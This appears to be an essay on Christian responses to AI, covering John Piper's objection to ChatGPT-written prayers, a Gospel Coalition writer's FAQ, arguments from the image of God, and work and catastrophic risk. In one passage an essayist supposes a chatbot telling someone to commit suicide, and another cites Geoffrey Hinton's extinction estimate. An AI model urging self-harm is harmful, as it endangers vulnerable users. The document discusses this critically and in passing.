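At TGC's 2025 conference, the pastor and author John Piper said he had asked ChatGPT for a prayer informed by the theology of Don Carson, the New Testament scholar who co-founded TGC. RealClearReligion's *The Real Problem with AI Prayers* (2025) recounts that he read the prayer aloud and the crowd murmured, apparently impressed. Piper then said it was not a prayer, because it came from a soulless machine and not from a worshipful human heart.

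Piper's objection applies even when ChatGPT makes no mistakes. His demonstration needed a good text, because the audience could have blamed the software for a clumsy one. If prayer is something a person does toward God, then he is right that ChatGPT wasn't praying.

Piper's argument doesn't show that a Christian can't pray with words ChatGPT produced. A printed prayer isn't praying either, yet Christians have sincerely prayed the Psalms and set liturgies for centuries. To rule out AI prayers altogether, Piper would need a further argument about where the words come from. Beach gives one that applies to some cases. A pastor who leads a prayer of confession that he passes off as his own is deceiving the people he is leading, and at a particularly bad moment.

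Carter's FAQ doesn't mention prayer, but Carter calls ChatGPT's explanation of the gospel "enthusiastic", a reaction similar to the murmurs of Piper's audience at the Carson prayer. The word fairly describes the explanation's style, which includes an exclamation mark, but Piper would presumably object if Carter meant that ChatGPT felt enthusiasm.

### The image of God

Many Christian discussions of AI start from the image of God, the biblical teaching that God made humans, unlike other creatures or machines, in his own likeness. Carter doesn't mention this teaching in the FAQ. His colleagues treat it as important, though one warns against relying on any single doctrine.

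That warning comes in an essay that The Gospel Coalition adapted from its book *The AI Apocalypse* (2026). The essayist compares today's Christians with nineteenth-century theologians who looked for God in whatever science couldn't yet explain. As the explanations improved, God seemed to have less and less to do. People now risk a "humanity of the gaps", basing human worth on whatever AI can't yet do. They said AI would never be creative or win at Go, but it has since produced paintings and beaten the world Go champion.

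Carter's joke about ChatGPT replacing Christian journalists sounds a little like this, since he measures them by what the program can't yet do. But he draws no conclusion about anybody's worth, so the criticism would be unfair to him. It applies better to ChatGPT's sentence about the human element if "personal connection" means a feeling of being understood, which chatbots can already produce in some people. It doesn't apply if the phrase means an actual relationship between persons.

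The essayist instead argues from the creation story that human worth doesn't depend on output, because God formed Adam and was in relationship with him before giving him any work. The essayist also argues that people are accountable in a way models aren't. If a chatbot tells someone to commit suicide, its makers retrain it, but nobody can punish it, because it has no interests that punishment could harm. The essayist teaches undergraduates and says many of them would prefer a human to mark their work even if an AI marker were more consistent, because the human can answer for the mark.

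"It cannot suffer" and "it cannot repent" are also claims about what machines can't do, which creates some tension in the argument, and the claim that a model has no interests could turn out to be false of a later system. The essayist could reply that suffering and repentance aren't skills people compete on. That helps, but the argument from creation is safer because it rests on what God did with human beings, and no discovery about computers would affect that.

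### Jobs, regulation, war and catastrophic risk

Carter's only comment on jobs in the FAQ is the remark about journalists. It implies that he thought a machine might eventually do his work, but he doesn't say whether that would be bad or what a church should do for members who lose their jobs. The FAQ doesn't mention regulation, military use or catastrophic risk. A short article on a week-old chatbot and church ministry had little room for these topics, so their absence doesn't mean Carter was unconcerned about them.

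His colleagues go a little further, mostly in passing. A Gospel Coalition essay on critics and pragmatists lists "AI warfare" alongside medical scans among the uses that existed before ChatGPT, but doesn't assess it. Another, on being human, reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of AI-driven human extinction in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent. It describes people with such fears as "not just cranks and crackpots", then turns to what AI reveals about humanity. That is a reasonable choice of subject, though a one-in-ten chance of extinction seems to deserve more than a paragraph.

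The same essayist does argue against some people's hope that AI will do all the work while everyone lives at leisure on a basic income. The essayist says work isn't a punishment for sin, because in Genesis God gives Adam and Eve their task before the fall. On this account, a basic income wouldn't fully make up for being replaced by AI, because the person loses more than wages. But the argument doesn't show that the work has to be paid. Someone on a basic income could still garden, raise children or write for a church magazine.
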